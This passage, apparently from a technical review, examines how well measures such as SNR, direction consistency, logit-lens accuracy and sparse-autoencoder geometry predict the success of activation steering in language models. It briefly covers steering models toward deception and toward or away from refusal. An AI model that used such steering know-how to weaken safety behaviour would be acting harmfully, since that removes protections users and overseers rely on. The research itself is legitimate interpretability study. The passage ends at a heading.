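| Gemma 3 4B | 0.81 / 0.79 | 0.82 / 0.81 | 0.71 / 0.66 | 0.39 / 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.69 / 0.62 | 0.63 / 0.64 | 0.55 / 0.58 | 0.16 / 0.06 |
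| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.75 / 0.68 | 0.68 / 0.73 | 0.47 / 0.58 | 0.25 / 0.05 |

Bhattarai and Alhanai call SNR the best predictor by both Pearson and Spearman correlation. Their results support this for Pearson, where SNR leads in five of the six models. On Spearman, consistency leads in all six, though usually by only 0.01 or 0.02, so the two are about equally useful for ranking concepts. Manifold capacity is usually a somewhat worse predictor and takes more work to compute.

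Intrinsic dimension is almost useless for predicting steerability. Its Pearson correlation with steerability is negative in all six models on the persona datasets but positive in all six on the safety and truthfulness datasets. The other measures' correlations never change sign. SNR's Spearman correlation ranges from 0.58 to 0.78 on the persona datasets alone, which are the ones most like Braun's.

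### Ranking concepts and choosing layers

A high correlation across all combinations of dataset and layer could mean that SNR predicts which concepts are easier to steer, or that it predicts which layers are better for steering any concept. Bhattarai and Alhanai use statistical controls to separate the two.

Controlling for layer amounts to subtracting each layer's average from the values at that layer. Suppose SNR averages 0.5 at layer 10 and 2.0 at layer 20, and one concept scores 0.8 at layer 10 and 1.7 at layer 20. Its adjusted values are 0.3 and −0.3, so it is above average at layer 10 and below average at layer 20. After steerability is adjusted the same way, any remaining correlation must come from differences between concepts at the same layer, so it shows how well the measure ranks concepts.

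Controlling for dataset subtracts each dataset's average over all layers, which leaves only the differences between layers for the same concept. This tests whether a measure can help choose the layer.

SNR ranks concepts well, with Spearman correlations between 0.67 and 0.80 in the six models. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, it would order two concepts correctly 74% to 80% of the time. For choosing a layer, the correlations range from 0.43 to 0.70, which corresponds to getting roughly 65% to 75% of comparisons right. Consistency gives nearly the same results on both tests.

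SNR looks better at choosing layers when measured by Pearson correlation, which ranges from 0.69 to 0.78. In Qwen 3 14B, however, the Pearson correlation is 0.73 and the Spearman correlation is only 0.43. A gap that large usually means that a few layers with extreme values on both variables account for most of the linear relationship, and that SNR ranks the remaining layers poorly.

Someone who steers at a single layer needs the forecast to work at that layer. Bhattarai and Alhanai measured the distance between the layer with the highest average steerability and the layer where SNR correlates best with steerability across datasets. The two are at most four layers apart in the Gemma and Llama models, but 11 and 13 layers apart in the Qwen models. SNR may therefore be noticeably less accurate at the layer one would choose for steering a Qwen model.

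The confidence intervals in this study are probably too narrow. For SNR in Llama 3.1 8B, the Pearson correlation is 0.69, with a published 95% interval of 0.65 to 0.74. The 38 datasets and 32 layers give 1,216 combinations, but neighboring layers contain very similar activations. If only the 38 datasets were independent observations, the interval would be about 0.48 to 0.83. The true uncertainty for new concepts is likely closer to this wider interval. Agreement between six models is reassuring, but all six were tested on the same datasets, so any peculiarity in the questions would affect all of them.

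Like Braun and colleagues, Bhattarai and Alhanai measure success by the logits of two possible answers. Separation has been a much weaker predictor of success when the model generates free text.

### Longer vectors push harder

Part of the correlation between separation and steerability could come from the length of the steering vector. Both studies add λs without rescaling s, so at a given steering strength, a longer vector changes the activations more. For small changes, the logit difference responds roughly in proportion, and its slope against λ is

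slope ≈ g · s = |g| |s| cos(g, s)

where g is the gradient, the direction in activation space that raises the logit difference fastest. Doubling the length of s doubles the slope. If the spread within the groups stays the same, it also doubles d' and quadruples SNR. Concepts with longer vectors would then score higher on both separation and steerability, even if the directions of all the vectors were equally good.

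Increasing the steering strength can compensate for a vector that is too short, but not for one that points in the wrong direction.

Braun's results are open to this objection because consistency in his data is nearly proportional to the length of the steering vector s. He finds that the individual difference vectors have similar lengths in all the datasets, and if they all had the same length L, consistency would equal |s|/L. A steering vector with a consistency of 0.48 would then be about 2.5 times as long as one with a consistency of 0.19. The true ratio is probably a little higher, since the difference vectors are somewhat longer in the most steerable datasets.

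The difference in vector length explains only part of the effect. The average shift in the logit difference was 2.74 in the six most steerable datasets and 0.29 in the six least steerable, a ratio of more than nine. If the shift is proportional to vector length, a vector 2.5 times as long explains a factor of 2.5, which leaves a factor of nearly four unexplained.

The share of anti-steerable examples was 17.5% in the most steerable group and 48.3% in the least steerable, and its correlation with consistency was −0.78. This pattern is even harder to explain by vector length, because a longer vector makes each shift larger but doesn't change its sign, as long as the response is roughly proportional. The link between consistency and reliability is therefore better evidence than the link between consistency and effect size, although most discussions of these measures focus on effect size.

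For the newer models, Bhattarai and Alhanai correlated the two parts of SNR with steerability separately on the 26 persona datasets. These are the Spearman correlations:

| Model | Squared length of s | Spread within the groups | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.64 | −0.57 | 0.74 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.62 | −0.59 | 0.62 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.74 | −0.59 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.54 | −0.44 | 0.58 |
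| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.49 | −0.30 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.44 | −0.31 | 0.63 |

In the four Qwen and Gemma models, squared length alone does almost as well as SNR, with a gap of at most 0.10, so length could account for much of SNR's success. That explanation doesn't hold for the two Llama models, where dividing by the spread adds about 0.2.

These figures are harder to interpret because they cover all layers together, and activations usually get larger in later layers, along with the steering vector's length and the spread. Depth probably doesn't fully explain the correlations, though, because it should make length and spread correlate with steerability in the same direction, and their correlations have opposite signs in every model.

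To largely settle the question, researchers could rescale every vector to the same length before steering, as Panickssery and colleagues did, and then recompute the correlations. Neither study reports this test. Without it, a high SNR is good evidence that an unscaled vector will have a large effect at strength 1, but weaker evidence that the concept would still steer better than others if each vector were used at its own best strength.

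### Geometric stability and the ranking of models

Raju (2026) reports the highest correlations in this area in *The Geometric Canary*, using steering vectors of a fixed length. However, he ranks models rather than concepts. For a task such as telling positive from negative sentiment, he examines which of up to 69 models can be steered. These are sentence-embedding models, which turn a sentence into a single vector and don't generate text.

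Raju trains a linear probe to classify the embeddings, scales its weight vector to length 1, and adds between −2 and 2 times this vector to every embedding. He measures steerability as the largest resulting drop in the probe's accuracy. He computes his predictor, supervised geometric stability, on separate sentences. It is the Spearman correlation, over all pairs of these sentences, between the cosine distance between their embeddings and whether their labels differ. A high value means that sentences with the same label lie closer together than sentences with different labels.

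Across models, this predictor correlates with steerability at 0.89 on artificial sentiment sentences, 0.96 on a standard sentiment benchmark and 0.97 on a benchmark for judging whether one sentence follows from another. The Fisher discriminant, an older measure of the distance between classes relative to their spread, correlates at 0.89, 0.89 and 0.95 on the same tasks. Geometric stability computed without labels correlates at 0.77 on the artificial sentences but only 0.10 on the sentiment benchmark. So how the embeddings are arranged with respect to the task predicts steerability better than how orderly they are in general.

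After controlling for the Fisher discriminant and another measure of separation, Raju still finds correlations of 0.62 to 0.76. He concludes that stability under perturbation matters in addition to separation. But his main predictor is better described as a third measure of separation that captures something the other two miss, since its formula involves no perturbation.

The way he scores steering also favors such measures. At worst, adding the same vector to every embedding makes the probe assign all the sentences to one class, which is still right for half of them on a balanced two-class task. The largest possible drop is therefore the starting accuracy minus 50 percentage points, which is 45 points for a model that starts at 95% and 20 for one that starts at 70%. Models with well-separated classes start higher and can lose more accuracy, so separation would predict the score even if steering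 affected all models in the same way.

Raju's comparison with random directions raises a similar doubt. On the artificial sentences, the probe's direction lowered accuracy 10.8 times as much as random directions did. The ratio was 2.7 on the sentiment benchmark and only 1.3 on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, yet that task produced the highest correlation, 0.97. Much of what the predictor forecasts there seems to be how easily a push in any direction disrupts the probe, whether or not that direction is related to the concept.

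## Whether a concept's direction reaches the model's output

Direction consistency, d' and SNR all describe the activations at the steered layer. They don't measure the effect of later layers, which could amplify the steering vector, cancel it, or turn it into a change unrelated to the concept. Billa instead applies the model's output layer to intermediate activations and checks whether it already gives the right answer.

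### The logit lens and the Linear Accessibility Profile

The activations at every layer are vectors of the same length, so the calculation that turns the last layer's activations into logits works on any of them. Researchers call this the logit lens, after a 2020 blog post by the pseudonymous author nostalgebraist. At layer ℓ it gives

lens logits = W · Norm(h_ℓ)

where Norm and W are the model's usual final rescaling and output matrix. Take the prompt "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,". If "Thursday" has the highest lens logit at layer 20, the answer is already there at layer 20, in the form the output layer uses.

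Billa's main predictor is logit-lens accuracy, the share of a concept's prompts on which the correct token ranks first. Gemma-2-2B has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so random guessing scores almost zero. He first measured accuracy on five families of prompts: arithmetic, geography, sequences, analogies, and word transformations such as opposites and plurals. In all five, it was zero at layers 0 to 15 of Gemma's 26 layers and rose steeply after that. Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B showed the same pattern, with zero accuracy in the first 70–80% of layers.

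Billa's Linear Accessibility Profile has three measurements, including logit-lens accuracy and the probe gap. To measure the gap, he trains a small neural network f to correct the activations h, so that the output layer receives h + f(h). The gap is the accuracy with this correction minus the accuracy of the plain logit lens. For arithmetic at layer 18, accuracy is 88% with the correction and 0% without it. For geography, the network reaches 100% at its best layer and the plain lens 28%.

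Billa interprets a large gap as information that the model has stored in a nonlinear form, but the network may be computing part of the answer itself. On sequences, it passes 50% accuracy at layer 1, before the model has done much computation, and a network can learn the small lookup table needed to get from "Wednesday" to "Thursday". High accuracy with the correction is therefore good evidence that the activations contain the question, but weaker evidence that the model has worked out the answer.

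The remaining measurement is sensitivity to small perturbations. Billa adds a random vector 1% as long as the activations, divides the resulting change in the final logits by the vector's length, and averages over ten random vectors. Steering has little effect at layers with high sensitivity, and the correlation between sensitivity and steering's effect is −0.71 over all layers and families. I would not make much of this correlation, because sensitivity depends heavily on depth.

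For arithmetic, sensitivity falls from 1,038 at layer 18 to 415 at layer 24, while the effect of steering grows over much the same layers. Billa checks whether depth explains the results for logit-lens accuracy but reports no such check for sensitivity.

### Why alignment with the output layer should matter

Suppose someone adds λs at the last layer. If the rescaling factor r stays about the same, the logit of token t changes by

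Δz_t ≈ λ (w_t · s) / r

where w_t is the row of W for that token. In Billa's experiments, s is the average activation on prompts whose answer is t minus the average on the other prompts, so

w_t · s = (average of w_t · h on target prompts) − (average of w_t · h on other prompts)

Apart from the rescaling, these are the average lens logits of t in the two groups. If "Paris" has a higher lens logit on prompts about Paris than on prompts about London, adding s to the London prompts raises the logit of "Paris". When logit-lens accuracy is high, there is usually such a difference, because the correct token ranks first on the prompts where it is correct and not on the others.

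A higher logit still has to become a higher probability. For small changes, softmax gives

ΔP ≈ P × (Δz_t − Σ P_v Δz_v)

where P is the target's starting probability and the sum is the average change over all tokens v, weighted by their probabilities. The target gains only if its logit rises by more than that average, and the gain depends heavily on P. If the target's logit rises by 1 and the others stay put, a token that starts at 0.4 goes to 0.64, but a token that starts at 0.001 only reaches 0.0027.

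Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, extend this argument to earlier layers. They replace W with the Jacobian, a matrix that gives the change in each final logit per small change in each activation, including everything the later layers do with the added vector. They also replace the single target token with a set of tokens that express the concept. The change in the set's total probability is then approximately the product of three factors:

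- capacity, which is how much the vector changes the logits at all (their standard deviation, weighted by probability);
- responsiveness, which equals √(P(1 − P)), where P is now the starting probability of the whole set;
- alignment, which is the correlation between a token's change in logit and whether it belongs to the set.

They measured capacity, responsiveness and alignment for 50 concepts in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Compared with cases where every factor was high, low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%. With low alignment, steering could make the concept less likely. The algebra guarantees this for very small pushes, and the experiment shows that it also holds for pushes of a practical size.

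The logit lens measures a vector's direct effect on the output through the residual stream. Near the last layer, this is almost all of the vector's effect. At earlier layers, the lens is a weaker guide to where the vector ends up, because more of the later layers can transform it. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) compares two ways to switch a model from one of 15 tools to another, adding the difference of means or adding a vector of equal length taken from the output matrix's row for the target tool. The output row worked better near the end of the model, but the difference of means worked better in an earlier band of layers. Alignment with the output matrix can't fully explain the result in that earlier band, because the row itself would then have worked at least as well.

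### Twenty-four pairs of answers

Logit-lens accuracy did not predict steerability across Billa's original, uncontrolled families (Spearman correlation 0.18, p = 0.54). These families differ in the number of possible answers, the prompt format and the number of prompts behind each vector. For example, "Spanish" is the answer to 56 geography prompts, while "dark" is the answer to only three analogies, so its steering vector averages just three activations.

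He therefore built 25 families to a common design. Each has two possible answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia", with about 22 items per answer and four prompt templates, or roughly 88 prompts per answer. One family dropped out because "inedible" is more than one token, which left 24 on Gemma-2-2B and 23 on each of the other four models. Billa compared each family's peak logit-lens accuracy over all layers with its largest ΔP. These are ten of the families on Gemma:

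| Answers | Peak logit-lens accuracy | Largest ΔP |
|---|---|---|
| he / she | 0.495 | 0.151 |
| plant / animal | 0.489 | 0.038 |
| Europe / Asia | 0.411 | 0.198 |
| metal / wood | 0.375 | 0.167 |
| even / odd | 0.265 | 0.006 |
| solid / liquid | 0.210 | 0.146 |
| hot / cold | 0.108 | 0.024 |
| big / small | 0.074 | 0.024 |
| land / water | 0.006 | 0.008 |
| ancient / modern | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Across the controlled families, the correlation is 0.86 on Pythia 2.8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B, 0.90 on Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.91 on Llama 3.1 8B. These are higher than the correlations for consistency or SNR, but the tasks are too different for the comparison to mean much.

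Much of the correlation comes from families where nothing happens. On Gemma, 12 of the 24 have a peak accuracy below 0.1, and steering never raises the target's probability by more than 0.024 in any of them. Billa calls this a floor effect and recomputes the correlations without those families:

| Model | All controlled families | Peak accuracy above 0.1 | Families left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.86 | 0.50 | 9 |
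| Gemma-2-2B | 0.86 | 0.52 | 12 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.86 | 0.93 | 10 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.90 | 0.86 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.91 | 0.84 | 14 |

Billa describes the signal as moderate on smaller models and strong on larger ones, but the smallest of the five models has the highest correlation. With so few families, the correlations are all imprecise. The approximate 95% confidence interval runs from −0.1 to 0.8 for Gemma and from 0.6 to 0.95 for Llama. Logit-lens accuracy is a good way to identify families that won't respond at all. Its ability to rank the rest is well supported on three models and unclear on the other two.

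The floor also has a mundane explanation, which is that logit-lens accuracy closely follows the model's own accuracy. In the original five families, logit-lens accuracy was between 0.47 and 0.95 on prompts that Gemma answers correctly, and at most 0.17 on the others. A family can therefore score zero because the model would never continue those prompts with "ancient" or "modern". Such tokens start with almost no probability and are hard to raise by steering. When Shafran and Geva steered gently enough to keep the text fluent, about 94.5% of the added probability went to tokens already in the top 2.5%. Checking how often the unsteered model answers correctly might identify these families nearly as well as the logit lens does.

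### Parity and gender

The even/odd family is the clearest failure. On Gemma, its peak accuracy of 0.265 is the sixth highest, yet its largest ΔP is 0.006. When Billa ran the family's steering vector through the output layer, the target token ranked 15,198th, compared with third for Europe/Asia and first for metal/wood. In his discussion, he gives slightly different figures for parity, a ΔP of 0.003 and a rank of 13,440, without naming the model. In his introduction, he cites parity as a correctly predicted failure with an accuracy of 0.02, but names neither the model nor the exact family. That accuracy cannot be for the even/odd family on Gemma, where the forecast was wrong.

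Part of the problem may be the accuracy measure. If the lens ranks "even" first on every prompt in a balanced family, it scores 0.5 without distinguishing even numbers from odd ones. In that case, w_t · s is close to zero and steering has little effect. The parity vector's length fits this explanation, at 13.9 compared with 112.5 for Europe/Asia. The average activations for even and odd numbers are therefore close together.

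Billa's other exception is gender, but his figures for it conflict. The discussion gives a ΔP of 0.012, while the table for Gemma gives 0.151, the third-largest effect. He attributes the low figure to "she" already having a probability of about 0.4, which he says leaves little room for improvement. This is unconvincing because 0.4 leaves plenty of room, and responsiveness at that probability is 0.49, just short of its maximum of 0.5. Plant/animal is a better example of a family with high accuracy and a weak effect.

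The target's logit in the projected steering vector predicts ΔP less well than logit-lens accuracy does, with correlations of 0.73 on Gemma, 0.78 on Qwen 1.5B and 0.84 on Pythia. If the argument about the output layer is right, the logit should be the better predictor. Billa suggests that accuracy captures more of how the whole concept is organized. A simpler possible explanation is that rescaling the vector before projecting it removes its length, while steering uses the vector at full length.

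All of these results are for single-token answers. Most traits that people want to steer, such as sycophancy, have no single token whose rank one could check. Billa proposes extensions, such as checking only the first token of a longer answer or adding up the probabilities of several tokens, but hasn't tested them systematically.

### Three regimes and the choice of layer

Billa uses the lens and the correcting network to define three regimes. If even the network cannot recover the answer, he concludes that the model has not represented the concept at that layer and that no steering method can work. If the network succeeds but the lens fails, the concept is present in a form that the output layer can't use, so the difference of means should fail, while other methods might succeed. If both succeed, the difference of means should work.

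The evidence is strongest for the last of these. Billa did not try other steering methods where the lens fails, so it is a prediction that they might succeed there. The claim that no method can work unless the model represents the concept is even bigger, since a vector could in principle supply information that the activations lack.

The regimes also give a rule for choosing a layer to steer, namely the one where logit-lens accuracy peaks. Billa tested this rule on the original five families by steering Gemma at every layer. The table shows ΔP at the best layer and at the layers chosen by three rules. The lens rule excludes the final layer, where accuracy is unusual on several models.

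| Family | Best layer | Peak lens accuracy | Always layer 24 | Peak probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.004 |
| Word transformations | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.243 | – |
| Analogies | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.149 | – |
| Arithmetic | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.120 | 0.113 |
| Geography | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.066 | 0.034 |

When the final layer is excluded, the lens rule always picks the best layer or one almost as good. If the final layer is allowed, the rule picks it for geography and gets almost no effect. Always steering at layer 24, the second to last, gets at least 79% of the best result without any measurement, so much of the rule's success comes from steering at a late layer. Across layers, logit-lens accuracy correlates with ΔP at 0.78. Controlling for depth lowers this to 0.51 (a Pearson correlation), so logit-lens accuracy carries some information beyond depth.

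Steering in the middle of the model is a common default, but it fails badly on these tasks. When Billa steered Gemma from London to Paris at layer 22, the model continued "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". The same method at layer 13 left the completion unchanged.

The tuned lens, which adds a trained correction at each layer, is more accurate than the uncorrected lens and finds answers two to five layers earlier, but it was a worse guide to which layer to steer. On Gemma, steering at the layer it indicated gave 47% of the best effect for sequences, 8% for analogies and a slightly negative effect for arithmetic, though it did find the best layer for geography. The model never applies the correction itself, so an answer that only the tuned lens can find may be no use for steering.

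The advice to steer at late layers is wrong for behaviors. Panickssery and colleagues got their largest effects around layer 13 of 32, a depth at which logit-lens accuracy was still zero in every model Billa tested. Billa's refusal experiment on Llama 3.2 1B Instruct also worked from the middle layer onward. That experiment used a different predictor, how well the refusal direction separates 40 harmful prompts from 40 benign ones, and its correlation with the steering effect across layers was 0.945. Low logit-lens accuracy at a layer is therefore a reason to expect failure when steering toward a particular next word, but not toward a behavior.

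### Good classifiers can be poor steering directions

The last column of the table gives the results of steering at the layer selected using a trained probe. Billa's logistic regression probe classified prompts with more than 93% accuracy at every layer for all five families, yet steering at early layers had no effect. For sequences, steering at the layer selected using the probe gave a ΔP of only 0.004, although 0.350 was achievable.

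He attributes the high accuracy to the activations' 2,304 dimensions. Having that many dimensions would explain high accuracy on the training data, but he used cross-validation, which tests the probe on prompts it was not trained on. The base rate may explain more. If the probe's task was to distinguish target prompts from the rest, as his description suggests, then always answering "not the target" would be right on 423 of 433 sequence prompts (98%), 90% of geography prompts and 88% of arithmetic prompts. Because the scores are above 93% everywhere, they are also of little use for comparing layers.

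This is compatible with the finding that separation predicts steerability, because the two results concern different directions. In a simple example, activations have two coordinates. The first is the concept (+1 or −1) plus a number for the topic of the text, and the second is the topic number alone. If topics range evenly from −5 to 5, the steering vector is (2, 0), and the +1 and −1 texts overlap heavily along it, with a d' of only 0.69. Subtracting the second coordinate from the first removes the topic and classifies every text correctly, so the best classifier points along (1, −1). Its perfect accuracy doesn't indicate how well the steering vector separates the texts. Steering along (1, −1) would also change the topic as much as the concept.

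Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole range of directions between these two extremes:

w ∝ (Σ + γI)⁻¹ s

Here Σ is the covariance within the groups, which describes how the activations vary together, and I is the identity matrix. A small γ gives a direction close to the best classifier's, and a large γ gives the difference of means. They compared directions at strengths that equally disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text, so no direction could do better just by disturbing the model more.

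In three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, the direction that best classified truthfulness or sentiment was never the best one for steering. The best steering direction was always closer to the difference of means, and this also held in 59 of 60 combinations of model, concept and layer. How much steering effect is lost by using the best classifier depends on the concept. For truthfulness, it had only 21% to 64% of the effect of the difference of means. For sentiment, it did about as well as the difference of means, and a direction between the two did 27% to 56% better, but that advantage shrank or vanished when the texts used for classifying and steering matched.

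Shafran and Geva recovered some of the loss by restricting probes to the directions that most affect the model's output. This lowered median classification accuracy from 93.8% to 90.4% but improved median steering scores by 17% on Llama and 118% on Gemma. Ordinary probes evidently rely partly on directions that have little effect on later layers.

Switching to the difference of means doesn't always help. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that detects whether a model is about to answer correctly. Seven ways of steering with this signal, including the difference of means and three trained adapters, changed the output but not in the intended direction. The evaluations were small, but they show that a probe can detect a concept that none of the usual methods can steer.

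The studies also differ in what they compare. Billa tried unsuccessfully to use a probe to choose a layer for a given concept, whereas Braun and colleagues ranked 36 behaviors at one layer. Bhattarai and Alhanai found that separation along the steering vector is useful for both choosing layers and ranking behaviors, but the accuracy of the best classifier is a poor guide to either.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

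A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features and usually label each one based on the texts that activate it. Steering with a feature means strengthening its direction, which requires no contrastive pairs. Choosing the right feature is difficult because a feature that responds to a concept in the input may do nothing to make the model produce that concept in its output.

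Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measure these two roles separately. They apply the logit lens to a feature's direction and take the top 20 tokens. The input score is the share of the tokens that most activate the feature which are also among those 20. For the output score, they strengthen the feature while the model reads "In my experience," and see how likely the best-ranked of the 20 tokens becomes:

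output score = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability, after minus before

A feature at layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B that responds to the word "primary" has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Strengthening it enough makes the model repeat "school". A feature for hair at layer 22 has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and strengthening it makes the model write fluent sentences that mention hair. Few features score highly on both. High input scores are typical in the first half of the model, and high output scores are typical in the last third. Logit-lens accuracy also rises late in the model.

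Keeping only features with output scores above 0.9 roughly doubled the number of concept-related words in steered text, from 0.5–0.6 per text to 1.1–1.4. This test is partly circular because it counts the same 20 tokens that define the output score. AxBench is a more independent benchmark, in which a language model grades each response on concept, fluency and relevance. On Gemma-2-9B, dropping features with output scores below 0.1 raised the average grade from 0.29 to 0.55 at layer 20 and from 0.39 to 0.47 at layer 31.

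Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over the scores published in AxBench, which were lower than their own unfiltered results. Compared with those unfiltered results, the gains are 86% and 21%. Filtering also removes concepts whose features have low output scores, while the competing methods were tested on every concept. The output score is therefore better evidence about which features will work than about whether SAEs rival other methods. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, use it as one of several filters and score close to LoRA on AxBench, but below prompting.

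Computing an output score takes one run of the steered model. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, try to avoid that run by using only the SAE's weights. Their main predictor is neighbor density, the average cosine similarity between a feature's direction and those of its 50 nearest neighbors in the dictionary. Strengthening a feature also pushes the model along similar directions, so if the neighbors promote the same behavior, a smaller push should be enough.

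They tested this on refusal alone. For each feature they found the lowest of eight steering strengths that raised the refusal rate by at least 10 percentage points. The table gives the Spearman correlation between neighbor density and that strength, so negative values support the idea:

| Model and layer | Features in the SAE | Only features that reached the threshold | All tested features |
|---|---|---|---|
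| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 16,384 | −0.288 | −0.206 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 65,536 | −0.435 | −0.394 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 22 | 16,384 | −0.512 | −0.222 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 24 | 16,384 | −0.125 | −0.149 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 16,384 | −0.546 | −0.523 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 36 | 16,384 | −0.327 | −0.258 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 131,072 | −0.188 | −0.188 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 23 | 131,072 | −0.220 | −0.220 |
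| Qwen3-8B, layer 18 | 32,768 | about 0.01 | 0.275 |

The headline figure of −0.546 is the strongest of nine results and excludes features that never reached the threshold. A forecaster doesn't know in advance which features those are, so the last column is more relevant, and its correlations are weaker in most of the Gemma tests. The result at layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B is not statistically significant, but the outputs there often became incoherent, so the problem may be with the experiment rather than the predictor. On Llama the correlation is weak but significant.

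Density fails more seriously as a predictor on Qwen. Among features that reached the threshold, it predicted nothing, and over all features the correlation had the wrong sign. As Khan and colleagues say, geometry still predicts whether a Qwen feature can be steered at all, but in the opposite direction from Gemma, so applying the Gemma rule to Qwen would favor the wrong features.

The weights were also used to distinguish features that need a strength of 3 or less (easy) from those that need more (hard). The AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen easy feature ranks ahead of a randomly chosen hard one, was between 0.610 and 0.822. Random guessing would give 0.5. Predictions of the strength itself were close to useless, explaining at most 7% of the variation.

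Even the better results don't show that SAE weights can predict which concepts are steerable. Every feature in the study had already been selected for being more active on safety-related prompts and for having a measurable effect on the output, and measuring that effect requires steering. Khan and colleagues also found that the neighbors of easy-to-steer features pointed toward refusal about 3.4 times as strongly as those of hard-to-steer ones. Having many close neighbors probably helps only when they promote the wanted behavior, and otherwise could just as easily cause side effects. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) found that the geometry of SAE directions, combined with activation statistics and each feature's direct effect on the logits, predicts such side effects better than how often or how strongly the feature is active.

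## Forecasting success in free-form text

Direction consistency and SNR predict steerability well on questions with two fixed answers. In November 2025, Bas and Novak tested a seemingly similar measure on whole written responses and found that it did not predict steerability. Their paper, also known as *What Can We Actually Steer?*, may have measured something different from the multiple-choice studies, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

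### No correlation across 50 behaviors

Bas and Novak steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15 toward 50 behaviors. These included personality traits, misaligned behaviors such as deception, stock characters such as pirates, public figures such as Marie Curie, and style cues such as double spacing. For each behavior, they wrote five prompts that call for it and five that call for the opposite or for neutral behavior. They combined each prompt with 20 questions, giving 200 examples per behavior, and computed the steering vector as the usual difference of means.

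Steering strengths ranged from 1 to 20, and GPT-4.1 scored the responses. Trait scores typically rose at low strengths and fell at higher ones, while coherence and relevance fell throughout.

They then correlated the separation between each behavior's positive and negative examples with the average trait score of its steered responses. The Pearson correlation was −0.045 (p = 0.756) and the Spearman correlation −0.122 (p = 0.397). With 50 behaviors, the approximate 95% confidence interval for the Pearson correlation runs from −0.32 to 0.24. That is far below the 0.69 that Bhattarai and Alhanai found for SNR in the same model, so the small sample doesn't explain the weak correlation.

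### Two descriptions of separation

Bas and Novak describe separation in two incompatible ways. They first explain it as the average difference between the activations on positive and negative examples, but their list of statistical tests describes it as the "mean difference of trait expression" in the data behind the vectors. That would be the judge's average score for the positive examples minus its average for the negative ones, a difference they also recorded as a diagnostic for each vector. Under this second definition, if the pirate prompts score 95 and the neutral ones 3, the separation is 92 regardless of the activations.

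The regression they report suggests that they used the scores. With a single predictor,

slope = correlation × (standard deviation of outcome / standard deviation of predictor)

Their slope is −0.055, about 1.2 times −0.045, so separation varied across behaviors about 0.8 times as much as the steered trait scores did. Such similar spreads are unsurprising if both measures are on the judge's scale of 0 to 100, but would be a coincidence if one were a distance between activations.

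If they did use the scores, the result would mean only that the behaviors that prompts bring out most clearly in the training examples are not the ones that steering brings out most strongly. It would have no bearing on SNR, d' or direction consistency.

If they used activations after all, they apparently did not divide the distance by the spread within the groups. Omitting this step would weaken the correlation but probably not eliminate it, since vector length alone partly predicted steerability in Bhattarai and Alhanai's tests of the same model.

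Bas and Novak also point out that larger training sets gave smaller activation differences but better steering. Averaging more examples shortens the steering vector by removing noise. If the difference vectors all have length L and an average cosine similarity of 0.1 with one another, the steering vector's length is about 0.44L with 10 pairs and 0.33L with 100. Both vectors are for the same concept, so the result doesn't show that separation is a poor way to rank different concepts. Among concepts with the same number of pairs, a longer vector can still indicate better agreement among the difference vectors.

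### Final scores and averages over strengths

Bas and Novak may also have missed a real relationship because they measured success by the final trait score, whereas the multiple-choice studies used the change that steering produced.

Differences in the behaviors' unsteered scores would not by themselves produce a correlation of zero. Suppose separation has a correlation of 0.7 with the change in score and none with the unsteered score. If the change and the unsteered score are independent and have equal variance, separation still has a correlation of 0.7/√2, or about 0.5, with the steered score, which would be easy to detect with 50 behaviors.

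The correlation could disappear if separation is also lower for traits that start high, which is plausible because some of the negative examples are merely neutral. A chat model is probably conscientious by default, so its neutral and steered responses would both score highly on conscientiousness, and the separation would be small. Deception would have a large separation and a low starting score. Such cases lower the correlation and could cancel out a positive relationship between separation and the change.

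Bas and Novak report an average steered score of 90.8 for personality traits, the highest of their four category averages. They compare steering with prompting but not with the unsteered model, so it is unclear how much of that score is due to steering.

Averaging over strengths could hide a relationship too. Bas and Novak do not state which strengths went into each behavior's average score, but if they averaged over the whole range from 1 to 20, long vectors would be at a disadvantage. Imagine two concepts whose trait scores depend only on strength times vector length. The score rises steadily to 80 when this product is 10, then falls to zero at 20 and stays there:

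| | Vector of length 1 | Vector of length 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Score at strength 1 | 8 | 20 |
| Best score | 80 | 80 |
| Average score, strengths 1 to 20 | 40 | 16 |

The longer vector looks better at strength 1 and much worse on average, even though both concepts are equally steerable at their best strengths. In the real data, trait scores for most behaviors fell as strength increased over the tested range, so much of that range was probably above the best strength.

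*Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) warns that strong steering often produces degenerate text, which a judge can mistake for the target behavior, for instance by scoring nonsense as hallucination. Bas and Novak's steered responses averaged only 49.3 out of 100 for coherence, and hallucination was among the behaviors with the largest gains over prompting. Some of their trait scores may therefore reflect degenerate text rather than the intended trait.

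### The response format

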